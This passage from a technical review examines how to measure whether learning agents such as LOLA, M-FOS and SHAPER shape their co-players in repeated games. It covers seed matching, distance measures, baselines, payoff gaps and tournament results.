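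The same problem can arise in the Coin Game, where a new coin appears at a random place whenever a player picks one up. If the suspected shaper reaches a coin two steps sooner than the naive partner did, the random number that places the new coin in one run may decide a player's move in the other. From then on, the two runs use the same random numbers for different events. Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "episode 12, step 7, co-player's move", so that the same event always gets the same number. They also suggest adding a partner that draws extra random numbers and ignores them, a check that is easy to apply here. If the co-player's trajectory changes, the matching has failed. An unchanged trajectory is weaker evidence, since the matching might still fail elsewhere.

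Even good matching has limits, because some events happen in only one of the runs. For example, if a coin appears only because the shaper took the previous one, the run with the naive partner has no corresponding coin.

Researchers who want only an average effect can do without matching. Independent seeds give a correct average for each partner, and the cost is that they need more runs. If Yᴬ and Yᴮ are the outcomes beside the two partners, the variance of the estimated difference over *M* pairs of runs is

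[Var(Yᴬ) + Var(Yᴮ) − 2 Cov(Yᴬ, Yᴮ)] / M

Matching makes the two outcomes rise and fall together, which increases their covariance and reduces the error. When Foerster and colleagues' learners use exact gradients, chance affects only the starting policies, so matching those is enough.

### What to measure

The distance *d* could compare the co-player's parameters, its action probabilities, the situations it encounters, its returns, or the equilibrium it reaches, and these choices can give very different results.

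Comparing parameters is the most direct choice and usually the worst. It can be misleading even in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where a policy has only five parameters. Willi and colleagues store each probability of cooperating as log-odds. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, while raising them from 5 to 7 raises it from 99.3% to 99.9%. The parameter changes by the same amount in both cases, but the second change makes almost no difference to an opponent.

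Neural networks add a further difficulty, because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these redundancies. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the output, so a layer of 64 neurons has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, equivalent orderings. In networks with the common ReLU activation, multiplying the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten also leaves the output unchanged. If the neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this moves the network about 9 units in parameter space. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have similar redundancies in their attention layers. Algorithms can reorder one network's neurons to match another's before the two are compared, but this removes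 only the redundancy due to ordering.

It is better to compare what the two versions of the co-player do. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the straightforward method of showing two agents the same observations and adding up the differences between their action probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means comparing five probabilities. Foerster and colleagues plotted those probabilities for both players at the end of 50 runs, and the plots show that LOLA pairs had learned something close to tit-for-tat. The pairs' returns alone would have been nearly as consistent with unconditional cooperation.

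The measurement also requires a way to compare two sets of probabilities. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), which measures how much a distribution *p* differs from a reference distribution *q*. Another is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability (amount times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) compares the two measures on bell curves of equal width, as when two agents choose how hard to steer. If the averages stay one unit apart while both curves narrow, the Wasserstein distance remains 1, but the KL divergence rises from 0.5 at a standard deviation of 1 to 50 at 0.1. Learners usually become less random as they train, so a KL measure can make a partner's effect seem to grow late in training even when the typical actions are no further apart than before.

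Comparing probabilities state by state gives weight to states that never occur. Against an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation always produce the same moves, although the policies differ in two of their five probabilities. A learner gets no gradient for a state it never reaches, so its probability there stays at its initial value. Differences in unreached states would matter if the co-player later met a defector, but they are little evidence of what it learned from its present partner.

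Measures of state visits avoid this by counting what actually happens. The standard object is the occupancy measure, which gives the discounted share of time that an agent spends in each state taking each action. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How does Your RL Agent Explore?*, treat learning as a path through these measures and use the Wasserstein distance *W* for each step along it. The distance has a useful link to reward. If rewards differ by at most *L* per unit of distance between neighbouring state-action pairs, the returns of two policies differ by at most

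L · W / (1 − γ)

A small distance therefore guarantees a small difference in return. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that they compare policies by the distributions they generate, not by their parameters.

But the bound assumes that both policies act in the same environment, and here the partner is part of the environment. A tit-for-tat player spends all its time in mutual cooperation with a cooperator and almost all of it in mutual defection with a defector, though it has learned nothing from either. Visits and returns recorded during training therefore depend on both what the partner does and what the co-player has learned. Researchers can separate the two by saving the co-player's policy from each run, stopping its learning, and playing both saved versions against the same test partner.

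Visits recorded during training still help show how an effect develops. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues tracked which kind of coin each player had taken last. Early in a trial, SHAPER had more often opened with a coin of its own colour (18% of the time) than with one of the co-player's (15%) while the co-player had yet to take any. Later, the players spent more and more time in the state where SHAPER had defected and the co-player had cooperated. Khan and colleagues interpret this as SHAPER first teaching the co-player and then exploiting it, which could not be seen from the final scores.

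Returns are the easiest measure to record and the one that people deploying agents care about most, but they are a coarse summary because quite different policies can earn the same return. The equilibrium the pair reaches is coarser still, and it doesn't show how quickly they got there, which matters if the partner collects rewards along the way.

Behaviour can be compared even across different kinds of network. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compares whole training runs by the networks' predictions. Changing the optimisation method or regularisation barely altered the path of training, while changing the architecture did alter it. These networks were not game-playing agents, so the result offers only tentative support for comparing co-players by their outputs.

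### Influence on the next action

An older line of work measures influence inside a single episode. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others did next. At each step, agent *k* considers actions it could have taken and works out how agent *j* would have responded to each. The influence of *k* on *j* is the KL divergence

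KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here *s*ⱼ is what *j* observes. The first distribution gives *j*'s next action given what *k* actually did. The second averages *j*'s responses over all the actions *k* might have taken, weighted by their probability. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one action reveals about the other.

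In two games with shared resources, agents with the influence reward eventually collected more as a group than ordinary agents. One influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its movement therefore signalled an apple outside a neighbour's field of view, and the neighbour changed course.

This kind of influence and influence on learning can each occur without the other. Suppose a player always copies its partner's last move, and the partner cooperates at random half the time. The partner's influence on the copier's next action is log 2, or about 0.69, in every round, the maximum for two equally likely actions. If the copier never updates its policy, though, the partner has no effect on its learning. Now suppose a naive learner cooperates half the time whatever its partner did. The partner has no influence on the learner's next action, but the partner's policy determines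 whether the learner's next update moves towards cooperation or defection.

Researchers could adapt the measure by comparing the co-player's policies after learning beside A and beside B. The adapted version would still face an objection that Zhou, Hong and Kao raise in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024). KL divergence measures how much a distribution changes, but not how it changes or whether the change affects anyone's reward. For example, if a co-player cooperates half the time beside a naive partner, one suspected shaper might raise this to 90% and another might lower it to 10%. The KL divergence from the baseline is 0.37 in both cases. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, however, the first change raises the reward of whoever plays the co-player next by 0.8 points a round, and the second lowers it by the same amount. A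 co-player's switch between two equally good routes to a coin could produce the same divergence without affecting anyone's reward.

Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that influence through messages is safer, because a listener trained only on its own reward can ignore a message that doesn't help it.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose "value influence", the difference between *j*'s expected return given what *k* did and *j*'s expected return averaged over what *k* might have done. Its sign distinguishes help from harm. But it measures the effect of one action under the current policies, and studying shaping requires measuring the effect of a changed policy. The equivalent for learning is to play both saved versions of the co-player against the same test partner and report the change in each player's return. Together with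 the action probabilities, these two numbers show how the co-player changed and who gained from it.

### Why one pair of runs can mislead

In a game with several equilibria, small chance events can decide which one the players reach. The standard example is Chicken, which, as Hutter points out, has multiple equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. A co-player might learn to swerve in one run with the suspected shaper and to drive straight in one run with a naive partner. The partner may have caused the difference, or the two runs may have reached different equilibria by chance.

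In the Tandem game, two naive learners with the same learning rate always make identical updates to *x* and *y*. The difference between *x* and *y* therefore never changes, and their starting values determine where on the line *x* + *y* = 1 they stop. Hutter drew both starting values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives the final *y* a standard deviation of about 0.7. Even with no shaper involved, two runs with separately drawn starting values would typically differ by about 1 in their final *y*.

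Starting two neural networks from the same weights may not be enough to make them learn the same solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order with every source of noise held fixed. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same change later in training did not have this effect. Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones, though more pretraining made some language models less stable.

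These experiments used vision and language tasks, and policies learned in a game may not diverge in the same way. They do show that a difference between two networks is weak evidence of anything until researchers know how large a difference a trivial change can cause. Researchers can check this by training the co-player twice with the same naive partner, adding a tiny disturbance or changing the seed the second time, and measuring the displacement between the two runs. The displacement seen with the suspected shaper has to be clearly larger than that.

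More runs solve most of the problem if each one repeats the learning process. Khan and colleagues used 100 seeds for their grid games and 20 randomly initialised co-players for the matrix games. Garcia Segura and colleagues had each trained pair of language models play 100 games. Each pair's games measure its behaviour after training precisely, but they all come from one training run, so they don't show how much another run would have differed.

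Averages can also hide how often the shaper changed what the co-player learned. Suppose a co-player in Chicken learns to swerve in 50% of runs with a naive partner and in 80% with the suspected shaper. The shaper might have changed the outcome in 30% of runs, always towards swerving, or in 70% of runs, with 50% changing towards swerving and 20% away from it. Averages from unmatched runs are the same in both cases, but matched runs show how often each kind of change happened.

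### The baselines

The choice of the alternative partner B matters as much as the measure. Researchers have several options, and which one fits depends on what they suspect caused the change.

The co-trained naive baseline pairs the co-player with another untrained naive learner to show what happens when neither tries to shape the other. Garcia Segura and colleagues pair two naive language models to establish "expected behavior when no opponent shaping occurs". Khan and colleagues use the pairing to show that constant defection is hard to avoid. With LOLA, this baseline isolates the effect of shaping unusually well, because researchers can switch off the shaping term without changing anything else.

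Comparing SHAPER or M-FOS with a naive learner isolates the effect of shaping much less cleanly. A trained SHAPER agent has played the game many times before it meets the new co-player, and its parameters no longer change. The naive partner is a beginner that is still learning. If the co-player learns something different beside SHAPER, the cause could be shaping, SHAPER's earlier experience, or its fixed parameters.

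Khan and colleagues therefore added the pretrained naive baseline. They took one agent from a fully trained naive pair, froze its policy, and trained a new naive learner against it. This tests whether any competent partner would have had the same effect. They worried that an experienced agent might break the co-player's learning, for example by taking all the rewards before a beginner could reach them. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, this baseline changes the outcome little, because the frozen naive agent has nearly always learned to defect and the new learner learns to defect against it.

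A pretrained naive partner is one fixed-policy baseline, in which the partner's policy never changes. A partner that always defects gives a worst case, and one that plays tit-for-tat shows how much a simple rule can achieve. Freezing the suspected shaper's final policy and using it from the first episode shows whether changing policy during the trial added anything. Different fixed partners can teach the co-player opposite lessons, so a result against "a fixed policy" can be interpreted only if researchers name the policy and say why they chose it.

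For the replay baseline, researchers record the suspected shaper's behaviour and train a fresh learner against the recording. The recording can't adapt to the new learner, so this tests whether the effect depends on the shaper responding to its co-player. If researchers record the shaper's policy for each episode, the replay can still return cooperation for cooperation within an episode, but a replay of individual moves can't. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner facing recorded moves should learn to defect, even if a tit-for-tat player made them, because its own choices no longer affect the other player's later moves.

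If a replay gives the fresh learner the same start, update rule, random inputs and sequence of policies as the original, the learner makes exactly the same updates. The replay is informative only when the fresh learner has a different start or different random inputs, so that a live shaper would have had something new to respond to.

None of these four baselines controls for everything that distinguishes a trained shaper from an ordinary agent. A fifth could follow the experiments of Jaques and colleagues, who compared their influence-seeking agents with standard agents and with agents that could see the others' actions but got no reward for influence. Seeing the actions helped a little, and adding the influence reward helped more. An equivalent for SHAPER would be an agent with the same network, memory and amount of training, rewarded only for the current episode.

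Attempts to define cooperation also depend on a chosen alternative. Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, define an agent's cooperation by contrast with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar situation. They include the reference agent in the definition, so readers can see it and disagree with the choice. Claims about shaping would also benefit from stating the reference agent explicitly.

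### The Tandem game by hand

A small example shows how much can depend on the baseline. Letcher and colleagues introduced the Tandem game with the image of a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways and push with forces *x* and *y*. They and Willi and colleagues state it in terms of losses, which are the payoffs given earlier with the signs reversed:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

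The calculation below does not come from either paper. The co-player is a naive learner that controls *y*. Every run starts at *x* = *y* = 0, and the step size and look-ahead rate are both 0.1, as in Hutter's simulations. Nothing is random, so holding the starting point and the co-player's update rule fixed is enough to isolate the partner's effect.

Whatever the partner does, the co-player follows the slope of its own loss, and at every step *y* changes by

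0.2 − 0.2(x + y)

A naive partner changes *x* by the same amount. Both players stop when *x* + *y* reaches 1, which leaves *y* at 0.5. If the partner stays at *x* = 0, *y* rises to 1. The two partners differ only in whether they learn, and neither accounts for the co-player's learning, but the co-player still ends at different values of *y*.

The LOLA partner adds its shaping term. A rise in *y* changes its payoff at the rate −2(x + y), and a rise in *x* changes the co-player's gradient at the rate −2. The product is 4(x + y), and multiplying by the look-ahead rate gives 0.4(x + y). At every step *x* therefore changes by

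0.1 · [2 − 2(x + y) + 0.4(x + y)] = 0.2 − 0.16(x + y)

Adding the two updates shows that the sum changes by 0.36(x + y) less than 0.4, so it tends to 0.4/0.36, or 10/9. At that point the players still have not stopped. Each step raises *x* by about 0.022 and lowers *y* by the same amount, indefinitely. The partner keeps pushing and the co-player keeps giving way. After 100 steps *y* is about −1.60 and *x* about 2.72. (Restoring the anticipation term that the original LOLA rule drops would bring the sum to 9/8 and make *y* fall by 0.025 a step.)

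| Partner | *y* after 100 steps | Difference from the naive partner | Difference from *x* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, learning alongside | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Pretrained naive, frozen at *x* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Fixed at *x* = 0 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0 |
| LOLA | −1.60 | −2.10 | −2.60 |
| Replay of the LOLA partner's moves | −1.60 | −2.10 | −2.60 |
| Fixed at *x* = 2.72 | −1.72 | −2.22 | −2.72 |

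A figure for how much LOLA moved its co-player means little without the baseline row and the number of update steps. After ten steps, *y* is 0.39 beside the LOLA partner and 0.50 beside the naive one. That difference of 0.11 is smaller than the 0.40 between the two unaware partners, the naive learner and the one fixed at zero. After 1,000 steps beside the LOLA partner, *y* would be below −21.

The replay reproduces the co-player's path exactly because the co-player's update uses only its own number and the partner's. If the fresh learner begins at *y* = 1, the recording still brings it to −1.60, because the effect of its start shrinks by a fifth at every step. A live LOLA partner that begins at *x* = 0 beside the same learner brings *y* only to about −1.16. The live partner responds to the co-player but moves it less than the recording does, so a larger displacement is not a sign of a more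 responsive partner.

The partner fixed at *x* = 2.72 moves the co-player further than LOLA does within those 100 steps, and most of that movement happens in the first 20. It has no look-ahead, no model of the co-player and no update rule. Its own loss at step 100 is slightly better than LOLA's (−4.44 against −4.20), while the co-player's loss is about 4.44 with either partner. The co-player's trajectory and its distance from every baseline in the table would be the same whether someone chose 2.72 after working out that the co-player would give way or the value was left over from an unrelated task.

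## What payoff gaps against naive learners show

Few studies measure a co-player's learning trajectory directly. Most compare payoffs. Researchers let two naive learners play each other, then replace one of them with the suspected shaper and see how the scores change. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Two naive learners that learn together end at a certain outcome.
2. A naive learner and the suspected shaper end at a different outcome.
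3. Nothing else that could affect the outcome differs between the two pairings.
4. Therefore the suspected shaper has shaped the naive learner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, there is good evidence that a shaper paired with a naive learner reaches a different outcome than two naive learners do. The evidence that the two pairings differ only in shaping is much weaker, since a trained shaper usually has far more experience than the naive learner it replaces. Even when shaping is the only difference, payoffs can be a misleading measure of how much the remaining naive learner changed.

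Chicken is harder because naive pairs don't always reach the same outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues used ten random seeds for their naive baseline in Chicken, instead of the five they used elsewhere, to estimate how often pairs reach each of the two equilibria.

### LOLA and M-FOS against a naive learner

Foerster and colleagues ran all four pairings of naive and LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.5. The average returns per round were:

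| | Beside a naive learner | Beside a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner gets** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent gets** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

They do not state how many runs these figures come from. Their separate 50-run experiment gave nearly the same averages for matched pairs, with −1.06 for LOLA pairs and a standard deviation of 0.19, so those results are reliable. But the argument depends on the mixed pairing, for which they give no spread. Lu and colleagues later ran that pairing, with ten runs per experiment, and got nearly the same averages of −1.30 for LOLA and −1.52 for the naive learner.

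Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms, over 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma, "indicating that it successfully shapes the learning outcome of other algorithms". This inference is weaker than the one from the mixed pairing because it relies only on LOLA's own score, and an agent can also score well by responding well to what the others do.

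M-FOS produced a much larger gap. It scored −0.51 against a naive learner, which scored −2.14, while two naive learners playing each other scored −1.98 each. Lu and colleagues trained one version of M-FOS with PPO and another with a genetic algorithm, and their main results use whichever scored higher, which was the PPO version against the naive learner. The genetic algorithm version scored −0.745, and its naive co-player scored −1.69.

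The naive learner's gain or loss is its score with a given partner minus its score with another naive learner. LOLA raised the naive learner's score by 0.45 in Foerster and colleagues' figures and by 0.46 in Lu and colleagues'. The PPO version of M-FOS lowered it by 0.16, and the other version raised it by 0.29. M-FOS therefore helped or harmed the naive learner depending on the optimiser, even though the objective and the kind of co-player were the same.

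### A small payoff change can hide a large change in behaviour

The scores also contain enough information to work out how often each player cooperated. With these payoffs, a player's average score is

V = −2 + 2 · (share of rounds in which the partner cooperates) − (share in which the player itself cooperates)

The two scores give two equations in two unknowns. Solving them gives

naive learner's share of cooperation = (2 · V_partner + V_naive + 6) / 3

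and the partner's share follows by swapping the two scores. The table applies this to Lu and colleagues' results. The shares are not in their paper, and like the scores they give more weight to early rounds because of discounting.

| Partner | Change in naive learner's payoff | Naive learner cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| LOLA | +0.46 | 63% | 55% |
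| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | +0.29 | 94% | 63% |
| M-FOS, PPO | −0.16 | 95% | 40% |

When paired with either version of M-FOS, the naive learner went from almost never cooperating to almost always cooperating. Its payoff rose with one version and fell with the other because the two versions cooperated at different rates. LOLA changed the learner's behaviour much less but raised its payoff the most. A learner can therefore be shaped without being harmed, and the change in its payoff is closer to a measure of harm than of shaping.

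In the PPO result, a large change in behavior almost disappears from the payoffs. The naive learner's cooperation rate was 93 percentage points higher against M-FOS than in a naive pair, which lowered its payoff by 0.93 points a round. Its partner's cooperation rate was also 38 percentage points higher, which raised the learner's payoff by 0.77. Had M-FOS cooperated in 48% of rounds instead of 40%, the learner would have earned exactly what it earned in a naive pair, and its payoff alone would have shown no effect.

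Foerster and colleagues' second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, is a milder example. When it was paired with a naive learner, each got −1.46. The naive learner did slightly better than when paired with ordinary LOLA, but by the same calculation it cooperated less, in 54% of rounds instead of 63%.

This calculation works only when cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. It also gives the learner's actions, not its policy, and the same policy can produce different actions with different partners.

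Lu and colleagues' plots help with this second problem. They show the co-player's policy over a trial and how often each outcome of a round occurred, and the policies moved towards cooperation. In the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues tracked the probability that a PPO learner picked up coins of its own colour, and M-FOS increased it. These plots are better evidence of shaping than the scores because they show the learner's behaviour changing as it updates. Each prisoner's dilemma plot covers only one trial, but naive pairs defect so reliably that chance is unlikely to explain a learner that becomes cooperative and stays that way.

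### Gains that need no shaping

The suspected shaper's own payoff can be even more misleading, because an agent can profit from what a learner already does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner with a random policy starts out cooperating about half the time. Before the learner's first update, a partner that always defects gets about −1 a round, one point better than mutual defection. This advantage disappears as the learner learns to defect, but it could dominate the average in a short trial.

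Some scores are too high for this explanation. M-FOS averages −0.51, which is possible only if its partner cooperates in at least 75% of rounds. A random policy starts at about half, so M-FOS's score is strong evidence that the learner changed. LOLA's −1.28 requires only 36% cooperation, so it would be weak evidence without the naive learner's score.

Matching pennies shows how much an agent can earn by prediction alone. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) proposed agents that model how an adversary reasons about them in order to predict its actions. A 2026 revision of the paper tested such an agent in matching pennies, where a win scored +1, a loss scored −1, and equilibrium play averages 0. The agent kept two models of its opponent, one that tracked how often the opponent played each side and one that treated it as a learner. It used the opponent's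 past moves to judge which model fitted better.

The agent averaged +0.45 against an opponent with a fixed policy and +0.42 against a naive learner. The agent can't shape a fixed policy, so it earned the whole +0.45 by exploiting that policy. It may have earned the +0.42 the same way, if the naive learner's policy changed slowly enough for the agent to follow. The agent may also have steered the learner somewhat, but the score isn't evidence that it did.

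M-FOS averaged only +0.20 against a naive learner in matching pennies. The figures show that a large gain in this game is poor evidence of shaping. They can't be used to rank the agents, because the experiments used different naive learners. The co-player's score adds no evidence, because in a zero-sum game it is the agent's own score with the sign reversed. Lu and colleagues support their claim of shaping here with a plot of the learner's policy, which M-FOS repeatedly moved back into exploitable play.

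### When both agents shape

If both agents are shapers, it is no longer clear which pairing is the baseline. Foerster and colleagues' four pairings form a two-by-two design, in which each player is either naive or a LOLA agent. Take a LOLA agent that gets −1.04 beside another LOLA agent. There are at least three ways to calculate what the partner's shaping was worth to it:

| Comparison | Difference |
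|---|---|
| Make only the partner naive (−1.28) | +0.24 |
| Use the partner's effect on a naive learner (−1.99 to −1.54) | +0.45 |
| Make both players naive (−1.99) | +0.95 |

Comparing LOLA pairs with naive pairs gives the largest figure, but it includes the agent's benefit from using LOLA itself, which is 0.71 beside a naive partner and 0.50 beside a LOLA partner. Switching only the agent to LOLA adds 0.71 to its payoff, and switching only the partner adds 0.45. These effects sum to 1.16, which is 0.21 more than the 0.95 gained when both switch. The difference is an interaction between the two agents, and the data provide no basis for assigning it to either one.

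Changing only the partner keeps the agent's own learning rule fixed, but it doesn't give a baseline without shaping. When the partner is naive, the LOLA agent shapes it and earns −1.28 to the partner's −1.54. The figure of +0.24 therefore compares being shaped by a partner with having a naive partner to shape. The effect on behaviour is much larger, with the LOLA agent cooperating in about 55% of rounds beside a naive learner and 96% beside another LOLA agent.

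In Chicken, the interaction is enormous. Lu and colleagues found these scores, with a crash costing each player 100:

| | Beside a naive learner | Beside a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner gets** | 0.0 | −0.97 |
| **LOLA agent gets** | 0.94 | −85.96 |

Against a naive learner, LOLA drives straight and the learner swerves. Lu and colleagues explain that after a single update against most random policies, a LOLA agent already drives straight with high probability to make the other player swerve. When two LOLA agents play each other, both do this. Their score of −85.96 means that they crashed in about 86% of rounds, because a crash gives each player −100 and the two players' payoffs from any other outcome add up to zero.

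A LOLA agent scores about 87 points less per round when its partner is another LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. This gap arose because the shaping failed. Each agent kept driving straight whatever the other did, and neither taught the other to swerve. The usual argument would nonetheless treat such a gap as overwhelming evidence of successful shaping.

When two shapers play each other, which one appears to shape the other can depend on the version of the algorithm and the starting policy. When M-FOS had to begin from a random policy in Chicken, it got −0.94 and LOLA got 0.87. When M-FOS could also learn its initial policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA and the PPO version of M-FOS each got about −1, as if they had cooperated. The genetic algorithm version of M-FOS got −0.73 and left LOLA with −2.09.

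### Reproductions and the DUOS tournament

Lee and colleagues checked many of the earlier results by trying to reproduce each older method before using it as an opponent for DUOS, their learned update rule. They wrote down what would count as a pass before running the checks, except for one later diagnostic.

| Method | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | Passed: about −0.48, with −2.17 for the naive learner |
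| LOLA pairs | Matched: −1.04, with −1.98 for naive pairs |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Fell short: 2.97 against a target of 3.15 |
| COALA-PG | Passed with naive co-players, failed with a mixed pool |
| Reciprocator | Passed on 8 of 8 seeds with the released code, 0 of 8 with the published formula |
| LOQA | Failed: 1 of 3 seeds with the published settings, 0 of 3 with those in the released code |
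| Advantage Alignment | Failed: 0 of 6 seeds |

The SHAPER score looks different because Lee and colleagues used payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Zhou and colleagues' method, Reciprocator, rewards an agent for returning the help or harm it receives.

M-FOS's large gap against naive learners and the outcome of naive pairs are therefore both reproducible. The failures are harder to interpret because no code had been released for COALA-PG or the Advantage Alignment experiment, and Lee and colleagues had to rebuild both. They left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of their tournaments, so their results don't rank either method.

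Lee and colleagues' Coin Game checks show how uncertain the size of a payoff gap can be. In the original paper, M-FOS scored 44.26 and its PPO co-player scored −24.62. When Lee and colleagues ran the original code, they got 70.89 and −75.00. M-FOS still outscored its co-player, but the co-player's loss was about three times as large.

One check of Reciprocator measured how often a naive learner picked up coins of its own colour, with 52% as the threshold for an effect. All four runs with Reciprocator passed, averaging 62%. But one of the two control pairs, in which both players were naive, also passed at 53%, so the check was judged uninformative.

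In the matrix-game tournaments, each pair of agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. LOLA used a model fitted to its opponent's observed actions. These are some of the average rewards per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Agent | Reward from the naive learner | Naive learner's reward | Average over all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.18 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.96 |
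| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1.91 |
| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 1.93 | 1.64 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.54 |

The naive learner's average payoff across its opponents was 1.64. Against DUOS it earned 0.90, close to the mutual defection payoff of 1. Yet by the last match it was cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. Again, this change would not have been visible from the naive learner's payoff alone. Against Reciprocator, the naive learner earned nearly twice as much as its opponent, so a method designed to influence its co-players can still earn less than one of them.

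DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma although it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Agents are ranked by total reward, so an agent gains more from a cooperative match it narrowly loses than from a hostile one it wins. DUOS also had the highest average across all five games, at 0.815 on a scale where 1 is the best score in a game and 0 the worst. Of the other methods that played every game, SHAPER got 0.713, M-FOS 0.614 and the naive learner 0.391.

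Tournament rankings depend heavily on which agents take part. In Chicken, M-FOS earned 3.91 out of a possible 4 per round against the naive learner, but finished last of seven because it kept crashing into other shapers. The naive learner finished second, ahead of DUOS, LOLA, SHAPER and M-FOS. Before Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to the Chicken tournament, DUOS was first and the naive learner fourth. A tournament score is useful for choosing an agent for a similar tournament, but it is a poor measure of shaping.

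DUOS's result in the Coin Game shows why a payoff gap against a naive learner may not be evidence of opponent shaping. DUOS earned 0.230 per step against a naive PPO learner, which earned −0.216, and it scored higher with all three training seeds. But the rule it had learned for this game was almost identical to REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method that ignores the co-player's learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that DUOS was learning like an ordinary learner in this game and not shaping its opponent. Two ordinary learning methods can evidently produce a clear, repeatable gap if one of them suits the game better.

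### More than two players

With more players, a shaper has to influence several learners who also influence each other. *Leading the Pack* tested shaping with three to five players in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and the Tragedy of the Commons. Everyone benefits in Snowdrift if at least one player clears the snow, and in the Tragedy of the Commons if enough players give up some of their own payoff. The study placed one SHAPER or LOLA agent among naive learners and compared the group's total payoff with that of an all-naive group, over five seeds.

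SHAPER did better than LOLA in most of the games. With three players, it exploited its co-players in every game. But the advantage of both methods over the all-naive group shrank as the number of players grew. SHAPER did worst in Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, where cooperation benefits players only if enough of them cooperate.

One reason for the decline in the prisoner's dilemma may be that SHAPER has just one action per round with which to reward or punish all its co-players. In the study's version, as in the two-player game, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives each other player two. A naive learner therefore gains from cooperating only if doing so makes others cooperate more by over half an act in return. If the shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its co-players who cooperated in the last round, and the naive learners do not reciprocate,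 then one extra act of cooperation in a two-player game brings a full act in return. With three players it brings half an act, which only breaks even, and with five it brings a quarter. The shaper could instead cooperate only when everyone else has, but then a learner's choice affects the shaper only if all the other learners are already cooperating. SHAPER can learn more complicated strategies than these, but it would still have only one action per round.

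The difficulty of discovering cooperation depends on how many cooperators a game requires as well as how many players it has. In the Tragedy of the Commons, three cooperators were needed in both the four-player and the five-player game. If everyone chooses at random, at least three players cooperate 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so cooperation is easier to discover in the larger game. Comparing payoffs across group sizes can therefore lead readers to mistake a harder game for a weaker shaper.

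Adding more shapers had mixed effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs. Beyond that, they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In Snowdrift, more SHAPERs helped because they could coordinate on leaving a naive learner to do the shovelling. In Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, extra SHAPERs generally did not help, although two of them coordinated in a three-player game. All these SHAPERs had trained only within their own fixed groups, so shapers from different developers might do worse.

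A group's total payoff also doesn't show who influenced whom. A naive learner may start cooperating because the shaper rewarded it, or because the shaper changed a second learner, which then treated the first one differently. To separate these effects, researchers would have to switch shaping on and off for each player. With five players, there are 32 combinations of on and off, or six if the players are interchangeable.

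Duque and colleagues' climate simulation has five companies and three investors by default. There are 256 ways to choose which of these agents use shaping, or 24 if the companies are interchangeable and so are the investors. The comparison with PPO groups covers only two of these cases, in which either all eight agents use shaping or none do. The Advantage Alignment groups became wealthier than the PPO groups while spending significantly less on mitigation. Their extra wealth could therefore come from a few influential investors, from the companies, or from all eight agents shaping each other.

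## Other causes of a changed learning trajectory

A model-free shaper differs from the naive learner it replaces in more than its objective. It often plays better and has more information about past play, it may start from a different policy, and it usually updates less often. Any of these differences can change what a co-player learns.

### Skill

Khan and colleagues encountered the skill problem in the Coin Game. Late in training, an experienced shaper could collect all the coins before a new co-player reached them, so the co-player got too little reward to improve. Its learning trajectory differed greatly from that of a learner with a naive partner, but the shaper's ordinary skill at collecting coins was enough to cause the difference.

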